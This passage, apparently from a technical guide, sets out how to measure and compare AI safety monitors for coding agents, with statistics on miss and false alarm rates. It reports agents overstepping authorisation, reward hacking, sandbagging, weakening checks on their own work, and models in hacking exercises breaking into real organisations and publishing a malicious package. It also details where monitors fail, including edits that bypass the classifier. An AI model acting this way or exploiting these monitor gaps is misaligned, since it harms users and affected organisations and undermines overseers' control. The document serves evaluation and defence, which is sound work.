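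*p* = 2 × P(*X* ≤ the smaller of *b* and *c*)

Here *X* is the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses, and *p* is capped at 1. The chance of eight or fewer heads in 22 tosses is 0.143, so *p* is about 0.29. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven in about 29% of such tests.

The totals alone could not have given this answer. A new version that lost six catches and gained none would also catch 164, but *p* would be 0.03. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with 20 examples, in which one method fixes eight of the other's errors and introduces one new error, giving a *p* of 0.04 from nine changed results. Five changed results can never be significant at the usual 0.05 level, since even five losses and no gains give a *p* of 0.06.

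*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) excludes any comparison with fewer than 20 changed pairs as too weak to interpret. That rule would work poorly for comparing two versions of a monitor, because it would discard a result of six losses and no gains.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If the team had tested the two versions on separate sets of 200 transcripts, the standard error of the difference would have been about 3.7 percentage points. On the same transcripts it is about 2.3, because many of the same transcripts are easy or hard for both versions.

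With a *p* of 0.29, the team cannot conclude either that the new version is worse or that the two versions are equally good. A rough 95% interval for the change in the miss rate runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 7.6. If the true rise were three points and the versions kept disagreeing on 11% of transcripts, the team would need nearly 1,000 harmful transcripts for an 80% chance of getting a *p* below 0.05.

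The test also leaves out the monitor's variation between runs. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed and does not show how much a repeated run would differ. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, about ten of the 22 changed verdicts could be noise. A team with several runs can instead use Miller's paired method, which includes every run. For each transcript, the team subtracts the old version's share of flags from the new version's. It then averages these differences and calculates the standard error from their spread.

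Finally, the calculation assumes that the transcripts are a representative sample of the harm the monitor will encounter, but teams rarely collect harmful transcripts at random. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the limits of their authority, applies the results of its McNemar tests only to the scenarios tested. A monitor team can do the same and report that the new version lost 14 catches and gained eight on this set.

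### Small sets and related steps

Sets of real harmful actions are often much smaller than 200. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 9% to 30%. If a new version missed 12% of the same 52 actions, the difference could be a real improvement or chance.

The textbook method for calculating a confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed miss rate. For nine misses in 52, it gives 7% to 28%, which is too low at both ends. For no misses, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the monitor were perfect. But a monitor with a true miss rate of 5.6% would still catch all 52 harmful actions one time in twenty.

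In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the textbook method on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer cases they contained it even less often. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method, which stayed accurate on small sets.

All these methods assume that cases are independent. If a team scores every step of each transcript, the steps from one run are not independent, because they share a user request, an agent and much of their text. A monitor that misinterprets the request may miss every harmful step that follows. Suppose 200 harmful steps come from 20 transcripts, ten from each, and the monitor always catches either all ten or none. The team then has only 20 independent results, and the true standard error is about three times what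 it would calculate by treating all 200 steps as independent.

Miller found an error of this size in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times larger after allowing for the shared passages. On another reading test it was only 10% larger, so the size of the error depends on how similar the related cases are.

The simplest remedy is to count each transcript once, as caught if the monitor flagged it in time. A team that needs results for individual steps can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random redraws of the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, redraws whole groups of related cases rather than single ones. For a monitor, each group would be a transcript. This does not make results from a very small set reliable. Bowyer and colleagues found that textbook confidence intervals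 were still unreliable on small datasets, even when adjusted for grouping.

Repeated runs raise the same problem. Ten verdicts on each of 52 actions are still evidence about 52 actions, not 520.

### Comparing at the same false alarm rate

A new monitor can catch more harmful actions just by flagging more actions overall. In the first section's fictional example, the old monitor flagged 44 of 50 harmful actions and 25 of 1,000 harmless ones at a threshold of 50. Suppose a new version flags 46 harmful actions and 60 harmless ones at the same threshold. A score of 50 may not indicate the same level of suspicion in both versions, so the team should raise the new version's threshold until it also flags about 25 harmless actions. If it then catches only 43 harmful ones, the apparent improvement came from an effectively looser threshold.

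The team needs separate data for setting the threshold and measuring the false alarm rate. If it uses the same 1,000 harmless actions for both, the measured rate will match the target by construction. It can instead set the threshold on half of the actions and measure the rate on the other half. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests more formal ways of keeping false alarms below a chosen limit. Most of them worked, but one exceeded its limit on one of the two models, so measuring the rate is still useful even when a method comes with a guarantee.

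Measuring a very low false alarm rate requires many harmless transcripts. Five false alarms in 1,000 transcripts is a rate of 0.5%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 1.2%. Two versions that appear to have the same false alarm rate could therefore have true rates that differ severalfold.

A monitor that only answers "yes" or "no" has no threshold to adjust. If the team can get the probability of "yes", it can use that as a score. Otherwise it has to compare the two versions' miss rates and false-alarm rates, and can call the new version better only if one rate falls and the other does not rise. If one rises and the other falls, the choice depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

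*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, shows that the catch rate alone can be misleading. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. A language model caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of the language model's alerts were correct, compared with 9% of the pattern detector's.

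### Must-catch cases and the release rule

A miss rate counts every miss equally. It improves if a new version catches eight more cases of minor overreach but misses the one transcript, caught by the old version, in which an agent wiped a production database. Teams can guard against this by keeping a separate list of transcripts that the new version must catch, whatever its overall miss rate.

Because verdicts vary between runs, the list needs a rule for how many runs each case needs. Flagging a case in ten runs out of ten isn't conclusive, because a monitor that misses it a quarter of the time would still do that about one time in eighteen. Showing that the chance of a miss is below 5% takes 59 runs without a miss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 50 to 100 runs for worst-case security tests.

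Requiring zero misses also has a drawback, because a reliable monitor can fail the test. If a list has 20 cases, each run ten times, and the monitor misses each case 1% of the time, it would get through all 200 runs without a miss only 13% of the time. A team could allow one miss per case and then run that case many more times. It should not excuse misses on a case because the old version also gave inconsistent results on it, since the live monitor may get only one chance.

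Averages can also hide a decline in how well a monitor catches one kind of harm. In Kaplan's experiments, harmful training made models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score across all the questions would not have shown this. Reporting the miss rate for each kind of harm helps, but it also increases the chance of a false result. With 20 independent categories and no real change, the chance that at least one will have a *p* below 0.05 can be as high as 64%. *SudoBench* ran 270 tests without correcting for this, and describes each as a separate diagnostic. *evalci* applies a correction across every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. Corrections also make real declines harder to detect, so for a monitor it may be better to treat an uncorrected result as a reason to read the transcripts and run more tests.

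A safer release rule sets a maximum acceptable rise in the miss rate and allows release only if the data rule out a larger rise. Releasing the new version unless it is significantly worse gives careless testers an advantage, because a small enough set of transcripts will never show a significant difference. In the example with 200 transcripts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rise is about 6.8 points, so the new version would fail if the team had set a maximum of five points. If the two versions were equally good but still disagreed on 11% of transcripts, the team would need about 270 harmful transcripts for an 80% chance of passing.

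*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies such rules to monitors for self-improving agents. The limits, set in advance, were 10% for misses and 5% for false alarms. In one test, a monitor missed nothing but failed because it raised false alarms 7.5% of the time. Another round required more than 20 failures by the agent but produced only 11, so the paper records the result as undetermined. Monitor teams need this third outcome so that they don't count a lack of evidence as a pass.

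A complete rule for the fictional monitor might read:

- At a false alarm rate of at most 2.5%, the upper limit on the rise in the miss rate is below five points.
- The new version flags every must-catch case in at least 58 of 60 runs.
- A person has read every changed verdict and found no new kind of serious miss.
- If there are too few harmful transcripts to meet the first condition, the old version stays in use while the team collects more.

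### Tuning on the test set

Developers usually test a new monitor more than once on the same transcripts, reading what it missed and rewording the prompt after each run. After enough rounds, the score partly reflects how well the prompt fits those transcripts in particular.

Luck alone can produce a sizeable apparent improvement. Suppose a team tries 20 rewordings with the same true miss rate, and any two disagree on 11% of 200 harmful transcripts. The best of the 20 will look about three points better than the average. This gap is as large as the difference in the worked example, and it would disappear on new transcripts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. In their simulations and in tuning experiments with eleven open models, reporting the winner's score could overstate performance and change the decision about which system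 to deploy.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is in practice. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that repeatedly optimising against a held-out set destroys its statistical guarantees. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and deliberately chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by their scores on the test data. This raised the scores, but often by less than the variation from other sources of noise, and the ranking of the models barely changed when every model was tuned in the same way.

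This is only partly reassuring for monitors. Fregonara and colleagues chose among 30 random settings for each model, and a setting such as the learning rate cannot encode the answer to a particular test case. But a developer who reads a missed transcript may add a rule to the monitor's prompt that describes it almost exactly. The new version will then catch that transcript, and perhaps nothing else like it. The comparison is also uneven, because the developer has tuned the new version on the current suite, while the old version may predate some of the suite's cases. Fregonara and colleagues call it unfair to compare a model tuned on the test data with one that was not.

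*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists high test scores with poor results in production, and failures on reworded test cases, as signs of overfitting. It recommends keeping a held-out set that never influences decisions about the prompt, and using fresh examples from time to time. Zhang and colleagues go further by freezing a shortlist of candidates after tuning, then repeatedly splitting a separate set of cases. They use one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other to measure the result.

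A simple arrangement is to keep two sets of transcripts, a development set and a release set. Developers can read and tune on the development set as much as they like. They run the monitor on the release set only when they have a candidate for release, and they use the candidate's miss rate on that set as the result. The fifth step of the procedure requires someone to read the changed verdicts in the release set, and anyone who has read them can write a prompt to fit them. The team can move those transcripts to the development set afterwards and replace them with new ones. Moving only the changed cases would leave behind the ones on which the versions agree, so the team should retire some unchanged cases too.

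In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, the monitor missed 13 of 64 failures in the second round of tests with the video game Seaquest. After further revisions, it missed 4 of 76 in the fourth round. The same monitor, with no more changes, then missed 1 of 20 and 1 of 70 in the next two rounds, which makes it less likely that the improvement was due to luck.

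## Choosing, labelling and renewing the test transcripts

A confidence interval accounts for luck in which transcripts a team drew, but not for how the team found them. In spring 2026, two tests of the live monitor in Anthropic's coding product measured miss rates of 5.7% and 81%. Both figures were correct for the cases tested, but the cases came from different sources and the testers used different criteria for what counted as harmful.

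### Four sources of transcripts

| Source | What it can estimate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | False alarm rate | Some "harmless" cases are harmful ones that nobody noticed |
| Real incidents and near misses | Miss rate on harm that someone noticed | Leaves out harm that nobody noticed |
| Prompted misbehaviour, in which testers tell an agent to do harm | Miss rate on the behaviour they asked for | Often more obvious than unprompted misbehaviour |
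| Synthetic cases | Either rate, in situations the designers thought of | The designers choose the mix and the difficulty |

Ordinary traffic supplies plenty of harmless cases but few harmful ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset, meaning that the agent weakened a check on its work without permission, for example by merging code that nobody had approved. A team that read 1,000 such sessions would find about 19 severe cases, and probably far fewer cases of harms such as a deleted database.

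A team measuring false alarms may treat all its unreviewed traffic as harmless because harm is rare, but this works only if harm is much rarer than false alarms. *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without a full review, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of the truly harmless runs and 80% of the mislabelled ones. Its measured false alarm rate would be 5.7%, and more than four in five of those "false alarms" would be correct flags. METR reports its own monitor results only on runs that people had reviewed.

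The harmless cases also have to be the kind of text the monitor will read. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but it flagged 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks.

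Real incidents have the advantage of being unstaged, but someone has to find them. METR found 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets round a task's rules instead of doing the task. It looked for suspicious scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used models to sort transcripts. A keyword search favours agents that write openly about what they are doing, and those agents are also the easiest to catch for a monitor that reads the reasoning. METR warns that the number of cases it collected does not show how often reward hacking occurs.

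METR also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, and found no natural examples. It therefore told models to sandbag, and collected 1,505 prompted runs. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the user had told them to sandbag. Those remarks would have revealed which runs were prompted, so METR had another model cut them. It put all the other reasoning through the same editing step so that signs of editing would not distinguish the prompted runs. METR still describes many of the prompted examples as obvious. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour in MALT, but METR does not consider a strong result enough to show that a monitor would detect real risks. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under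 1% to 23% depending on how the harmful transcripts were produced.

Synthetic cases can tempt an agent to misbehave without telling it to. *SNARE* (2026) generates ordinary requests that tempt coding agents to overstep. In one, the user asks only for a database migration, and all four agents shown leaked production credentials while doing it. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of runs across the benchmark. Small design choices can change these rates a lot. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the task stated what the user had authorised, and in 17.1% of runs on otherwise identical tasks without that statement.

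If the harmful and harmless cases differ in some incidental way, a monitor can score well by recognising that difference. To prevent this, *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* provides 550 harmless runs by the model that produced the benchmark's attacks. The runs cover the same 116 tasks, and each task is as common among the harmless runs as among the attacks. A monitor therefore cannot use the model's style or the choice of task to tell the two apart.

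### Auto mode and its three test sets

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that replaces most of the user's approvals with automatic decisions. Anthropic sorts tool calls into three tiers. Tier 1 allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, along with calls that match the user's narrow permission rules. Tier 2 allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the live classifier in tier 3.

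The classifier's two stages, the fast filter and the slower check, read the same text except for the final instruction. The shared prompt has more than twenty rules about what to block, a few exceptions, and instructions for judging what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets in March 2026.

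| Test set | Cases | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The synthetic leaks include posting sensitive data to a website, pushing code to an untrusted server and hiding credentials in a web address. The classifier missed them a third as often as the real overeager actions, even though many of the leaks were disguised. One likely reason is that sending credentials to a stranger looks wrong whatever the user asked for, whereas deleting a branch may be what the user wanted. Pooling the two harmful sets would give a miss rate of about 6%, which would almost entirely reflect the data leaks.

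The set of real actions is small because, for each case, Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to notice, save and label it. With only 52 cases, the 17% figure is imprecise. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or something had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that an employee approved and nobody later questioned. Those may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch, so the 17% is probably too low.

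Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set, and rejected a version of the classifier that read more of the transcript, partly because that version did worse on the set. The 52 actions were therefore part of the development set, which is another reason to expect more misses on new cases.

### Dangerous commands that people approved

A later experiment makes it possible to estimate the bias from selecting cases that people noticed. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

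The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

If Anthropic had built a test set from only the 143 commands that testers refused, auto mode would have missed six, or 4.2%. On all 1,053 commands it missed 116, or 11%. Selecting only the cases that people noticed would therefore have cut the measured miss rate by more than half. The ratio may differ for the 52 real actions, since Anthropic's staff were doing their own work and later flags recovered some of the actions they approved, but this selection would probably still lower the measured miss rate.

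Because Anthropic planted the commands, it knew about every dangerous one, including those that everybody missed, but the test was less realistic. The commands were clearly dangerous, and a command swapped into an unrelated session probably has no context that looks like the user's consent. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the real overeager actions happened because something was mistaken for consent, so the miss rate could be higher in practice than the 11% measured here.

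Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how common such harm is overall. Users may also choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

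### Why another test found that auto mode missed 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 synthetic requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. Many of the requests were deliberately vague. For each one, a reference answer listed the objects the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them would affect an object not on the list. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

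Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from which actions each test counted. In 93 of the 253 actions, the agent edited a file in the project folder, which tier 2 allowed without sending it to the classifier. Often the agent could not find the usual command, so it edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects instead. All 51 harmful edits went through. On the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 64 of 91 harmful ones, or 70.3%, and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Rescoring the classifier on its recorded inputs would measure only that 70.3% miss rate. Including the harmful edits raises the rate to 81%, and measuring that requires recordings of the actions that bypassed the classifier.

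Labelling mistakes explain very little of the miss rate. Ji and colleagues had Claude Opus compare each action with the reference answer, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

The rule behind the labels matters more. In a quarter of the requests, the user asks about "the stale jobs" rather than "my stale jobs", yet the reference answer still permits only the user's own. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors, Codex and Qwen Code. Of the three agents' 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output.

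Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the missing rule to the request and resubmitted the recorded actions to each product's monitor, without carrying them out. For a file cleanup, the sentence might limit deletion to files in the development environment that belong to a named user and project.

| Product | Harmful actions | Missed, original request | Missed, rule stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule stated |
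|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for Claude Code come from only 24 harmful actions. Its monitor missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three runs on the original requests. It missed two when the rule was stated, which is still a large improvement on any of those runs. But this is a best case, because Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the reference answers, and a real user's instructions would leave more out.

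The original misses should count as real errors, because Anthropic's own rules treat the agent's choices as unauthorised and the company gives the branch accident as an example of what auto mode should block. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 out-of-scope branch deletions. But a monitor that blocked every action after a vague request would also stop much of what the user wanted. In some of these cases the only good answer is to ask the user, which a label of harmful or harmless cannot record.

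The mix of cases also affects the total. File cleanup accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and its miss rate is 93%, compared with 53% for cancelling jobs. Ji and colleagues also placed permitted and forbidden objects with similar names side by side, which makes mistakes more likely than in most real work. They state that their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. The file edits account for about 11 points of the gap. The rest cannot be divided exactly between the labels and case difficulty, because no test changed one while holding the other fixed across both sets.

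Yang and colleagues' recordings also show why a test set needs authorised actions as well as harmful ones. When they sent Claude Code's recorded requests to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, the number of harmful actions missed fell from 10 of 24 to one. The model had refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On 224 authorised actions from another benchmark, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

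### Labelling an action or a whole run

In the branch example, only the delete command is harmful. If a team labels the whole run as harmful, a monitor that flags the harmless list command and then allows the deletion will get credit for a catch. If the team labels each action, the same result will count as a false alarm and a miss. A live monitor has to stop the right action, so testing it requires a label for each one. A label for the whole run can be enough for an offline monitor that only selects runs for people to read.

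Whole-run labels can also make a monitor look worse than it is. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents through conversation, includes 1,242 harmless runs for each defence. One defence, Tool-Guard, blocked at least one call in 32 of them. Counting by run gives 32 false alarms, but the task did not authorise any of the blocked calls.

A second defence, Policy-Guard, blocked at least one call in 307 harmless runs. Of the blocked calls, 52 were unauthorised. Another 175 were authorised and went through later, once the agent had completed a step such as getting the user's confirmation. The remaining 147 were authorised but never went through, and the agent failed its task in 100 of the 101 runs where this happened. A false alarm that only delays a call does much less harm than one that ends in a failed task, so the label should record which one happened.

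### When the label depends on what the user meant

The same delete command is harmless if the user asked for it and harmful if not. Each label therefore needs a note of its basis, such as the user's words, an earlier tool result, a company policy or the labeller's own assumption. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting this basis with every miss rate, along with what the request stated and what the monitor could see.

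Sometimes the monitor's input lacks the fact that makes an action harmful. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result that auto mode's classifier does not read. The action is still harmful, so missing it counts towards the miss rate that users experience. But rewording the monitor's prompt cannot fix such a miss, so it helps to mark these cases and also count them separately. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) allows the labels "true", "false", "excluded" and "unknown", with "unknown" covering seven kinds of missing evidence.

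People and models will disagree about some cases, and an overall agreement rate can hide where they disagree. In *SudoBench*, two Claude models labelled why agents had refused 500 requests. The smaller model agreed with the larger one on 95.5% of the refusals that the larger one attributed to missing authorisation, but on only 38.0% of those that the larger one attributed to an unrelated reason. Refusals in the second group were a tenth of the total, so they had little effect on the overall rate.

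Disputed cases are often the hard ones, so leaving them all out makes a monitor look better. A team can instead mark them as disputed and report the miss rate with and without them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* has its judge mark a case as a "tough call" if repeated judgements would split about evenly. It also has a model from another company argue against each severe finding before deciding whether to overturn it. This removes false accusations, but it cannot recover severe cases that the first judge missed, so the 1.9% may be too low.

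### Labels from a model related to the monitor

Reading long transcripts is slow, so teams often have a language model label them. If the labelling model is similar to the monitor's model, both may make the same mistakes. When the monitor passes a harmful action and the labelling model labels it harmless, the test records the miss as a correct pass.

Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful actions, of which the monitor misses 20. A labelling model wrongly marks 15 of the 100 as harmless. If its errors are unrelated to the monitor's, about three of the 15 will be among the monitor's misses. The team will then count about 17 misses in 85 harmful actions, which gives the correct rate of 20%. But if all 15 are among the monitor's misses, the team will count five misses in 85 and report a miss rate of 6%.

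Ji and colleagues used a Claude model to label the decisions of a Claude monitor, but the reference answers left the labelling model little room for judgement. Labelling with a related model is riskier when there is no outside standard for the labels. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on tool calls that one larger model had both written and labelled, and calls the classifier a compressed version of the larger model's judgements. Testing it on more calls labelled by that model would mainly have measured how well it had copied the model. *SilentCall* instead used attacks that a separate program had built. The classifier flagged all 3,181 attacks, but also 16% of 6,826 harmless calls.

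A team can reduce shared errors by using a labelling model from another developer and having people check a random sample without seeing the monitor's verdict. The sample has to include actions that the monitor passed, because checking only flagged actions will never reveal a miss.

### Duplicates, held-out cases and leaks

An agent whose action is blocked often tries again, so one decision can appear several times in a recording. In Ji and colleagues' test, agents retried blocked restart commands one by one, which increased the number of both actions and false alarms. A team can merge such repeats, or at least count them as one group.

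Near-duplicates cause more trouble when a team splits its transcripts into a development set and a release set. If ten cases share a template and five go into each set, a developer who fixes the monitor on the first five has also fixed it on the others. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* therefore sorted its 2,643 synthetic tool calls into 106 families and kept each family whole, using 62 for development and holding out 44. After the first experiments, it added 320 cases from 16 new scenarios and sealed them until the test, in case the results were specific to the existing scenarios.

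An outside group can ensure that developers have no access to the held-out cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode. Anthropic improved auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

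Published transcripts can also end up in the training data of the monitor's underlying model. METR released only 7,179 of its 10,919 transcripts, all from tasks that were already public, and held back the rest to avoid contamination. Private transcripts can end up in training data too. The real sessions that Anthropic graded came from users who had agreed to let their data be used for both training and analysis, so a company in that position has to keep its test sessions out of training. A monitor's prompt often contains worked examples, and a transcript used as one of them can no longer serve as a test of that monitor.

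If a team suspects a leak, it can compare the monitor's miss rate on older public cases with its miss rate on private or newly recorded cases of the same kind. A much lower miss rate on the public cases suggests a leak, although those cases may simply be easier.

### Adding and retiring cases

Once a monitor is live, the actions it blocks are the easiest source of new harmful transcripts. Using them to compare it with the next version is unfair, because the old version caught every one and the new version can at best match it. Collecting only the misses that users report favours the new version instead, since the old one failed on all of them. A team needs some cases that neither version helped to select, for example from random audits, a different monitor or outside testers.

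Random audits find few harmful actions, but a team can sample suspicious actions more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. If it reviews every action with a middling score and one in a thousand of those with a low score, each harmful action it finds in the low group stands for about a thousand. This estimate of the miss rate is noisy but includes harm that nobody had noticed.

Labels can go out of date when the policy behind them changes. By August 2026, Anthropic had decided that auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, even if the user asks for it. An older transcript in which the user explicitly requested such an upload might be labelled "harmless", and a monitor that correctly blocked it under the new policy would appear to raise a false alarm. If a team records the policy version used for each label, it can find the cases it needs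 to relabel.

Other cases stop being useful because the tool involved no longer exists or the cases have become public. Removing them changes the miss rate even if the monitor stays the same. To keep results comparable over time, a team can run the current monitor on both the old and new sets when it updates the set. If the miss rate is 12% on the old set and 18% on the new one, the six-point rise comes from the change in cases.

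### A cheaper subset

As a test set grows, running it after every small change costs more. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), Ayyad, Wang and colleagues looked for a small part of a benchmark that would predict a coding agent's score on the whole benchmark. They grouped the tasks by how often earlier runs had solved them. Within each group, they converted the transcripts into lists of numbers that represent the agent's behaviour, then picked the tasks closest to the group's average.

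Using only 10% of the tasks, chosen this way, cut the cost by about 90% and predicted the share of tasks solved with a median error below five percentage points and worst errors of about nine. Leaving out the grouping raised the error by 30% to 37%. The method also beat random selection within the groups, but its advantage shrank as the subset grew, and at 30% of the tasks random selection within the groups did about as well on average.

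Ayyad and colleagues suggest running the full benchmark regularly, such as weekly, and using the subset to test changes in between. Each full run supplies new transcripts for choosing the next subset. If full runs are infrequent, they recommend using only the latest two or three, because older ones may no longer reflect how the agent behaves. They also warn that picking typical cases can miss unusual failures. After a change to the agent's design, they recommend a variant that reserves a tenth of the subset for the most unusual cases.

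They measured how well agents solve tasks, and nobody has shown that the method works for monitors. A team could try it by grouping harmful transcripts according to how often recent monitor versions caught them. The must-catch cases would still have to run every time, because a typical transcript is a poor substitute for a rare and serious one. The savings are smaller for a monitor, since rescoring does not require running the agent again. A small subset also provides little evidence about the difference between two versions. In the earlier example, the old and new monitors disagreed on 22 of 200 harmful transcripts, so a 10% subset would include about two of those disagreements.

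## Testing monitors on the transcripts of real incidents

Few developers have transcripts of serious harm that nobody staged. In 2026 Anthropic found seven runs with such harm in its records and used some of them to check which of its monitors would have caught the behaviour. It published the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The runs came from four Claude models doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system and retrieves hidden data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they got into the real systems of outside organisations. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, also published a malicious software package that outside machines installed.

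### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic did not notice any of the incidents when they happened. It began looking in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and had identified three incidents by the second day. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact had not detected anything either.

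That review relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. The review apparently missed this incident because the search had not selected its transcript, so a better monitor would not have caught it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). The first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

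Finding the known incidents again is a weak check on the scan. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first stage would also have missed any harm that left no sign of internet access.

Sampling is a poor way to find harm this rare, though Anthropic had mostly relied on it for its evaluations. A random 1% sample of the 481 million would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs.

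### What the monitors flagged

The results cover the first three incidents. Most figures are shares of an agent's actions or turns, not shares of incidents caught.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, no share given |
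| Offline monitor, without reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Not flagged |
| New live monitors | Caught, no share given | Caught, no share given | Caught, no share given |

The cyber classifiers are meant to stop customers from using Claude for hacking. Anthropic tested the versions that protect three of its models. All of them flagged every transcript within the first 7,000 tokens, before the instructions ended, probably because the instructions describe an offensive hacking exercise. Those early flags don't show how the classifiers would score the agent's conduct, so Anthropic also ran them on the actions alone. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

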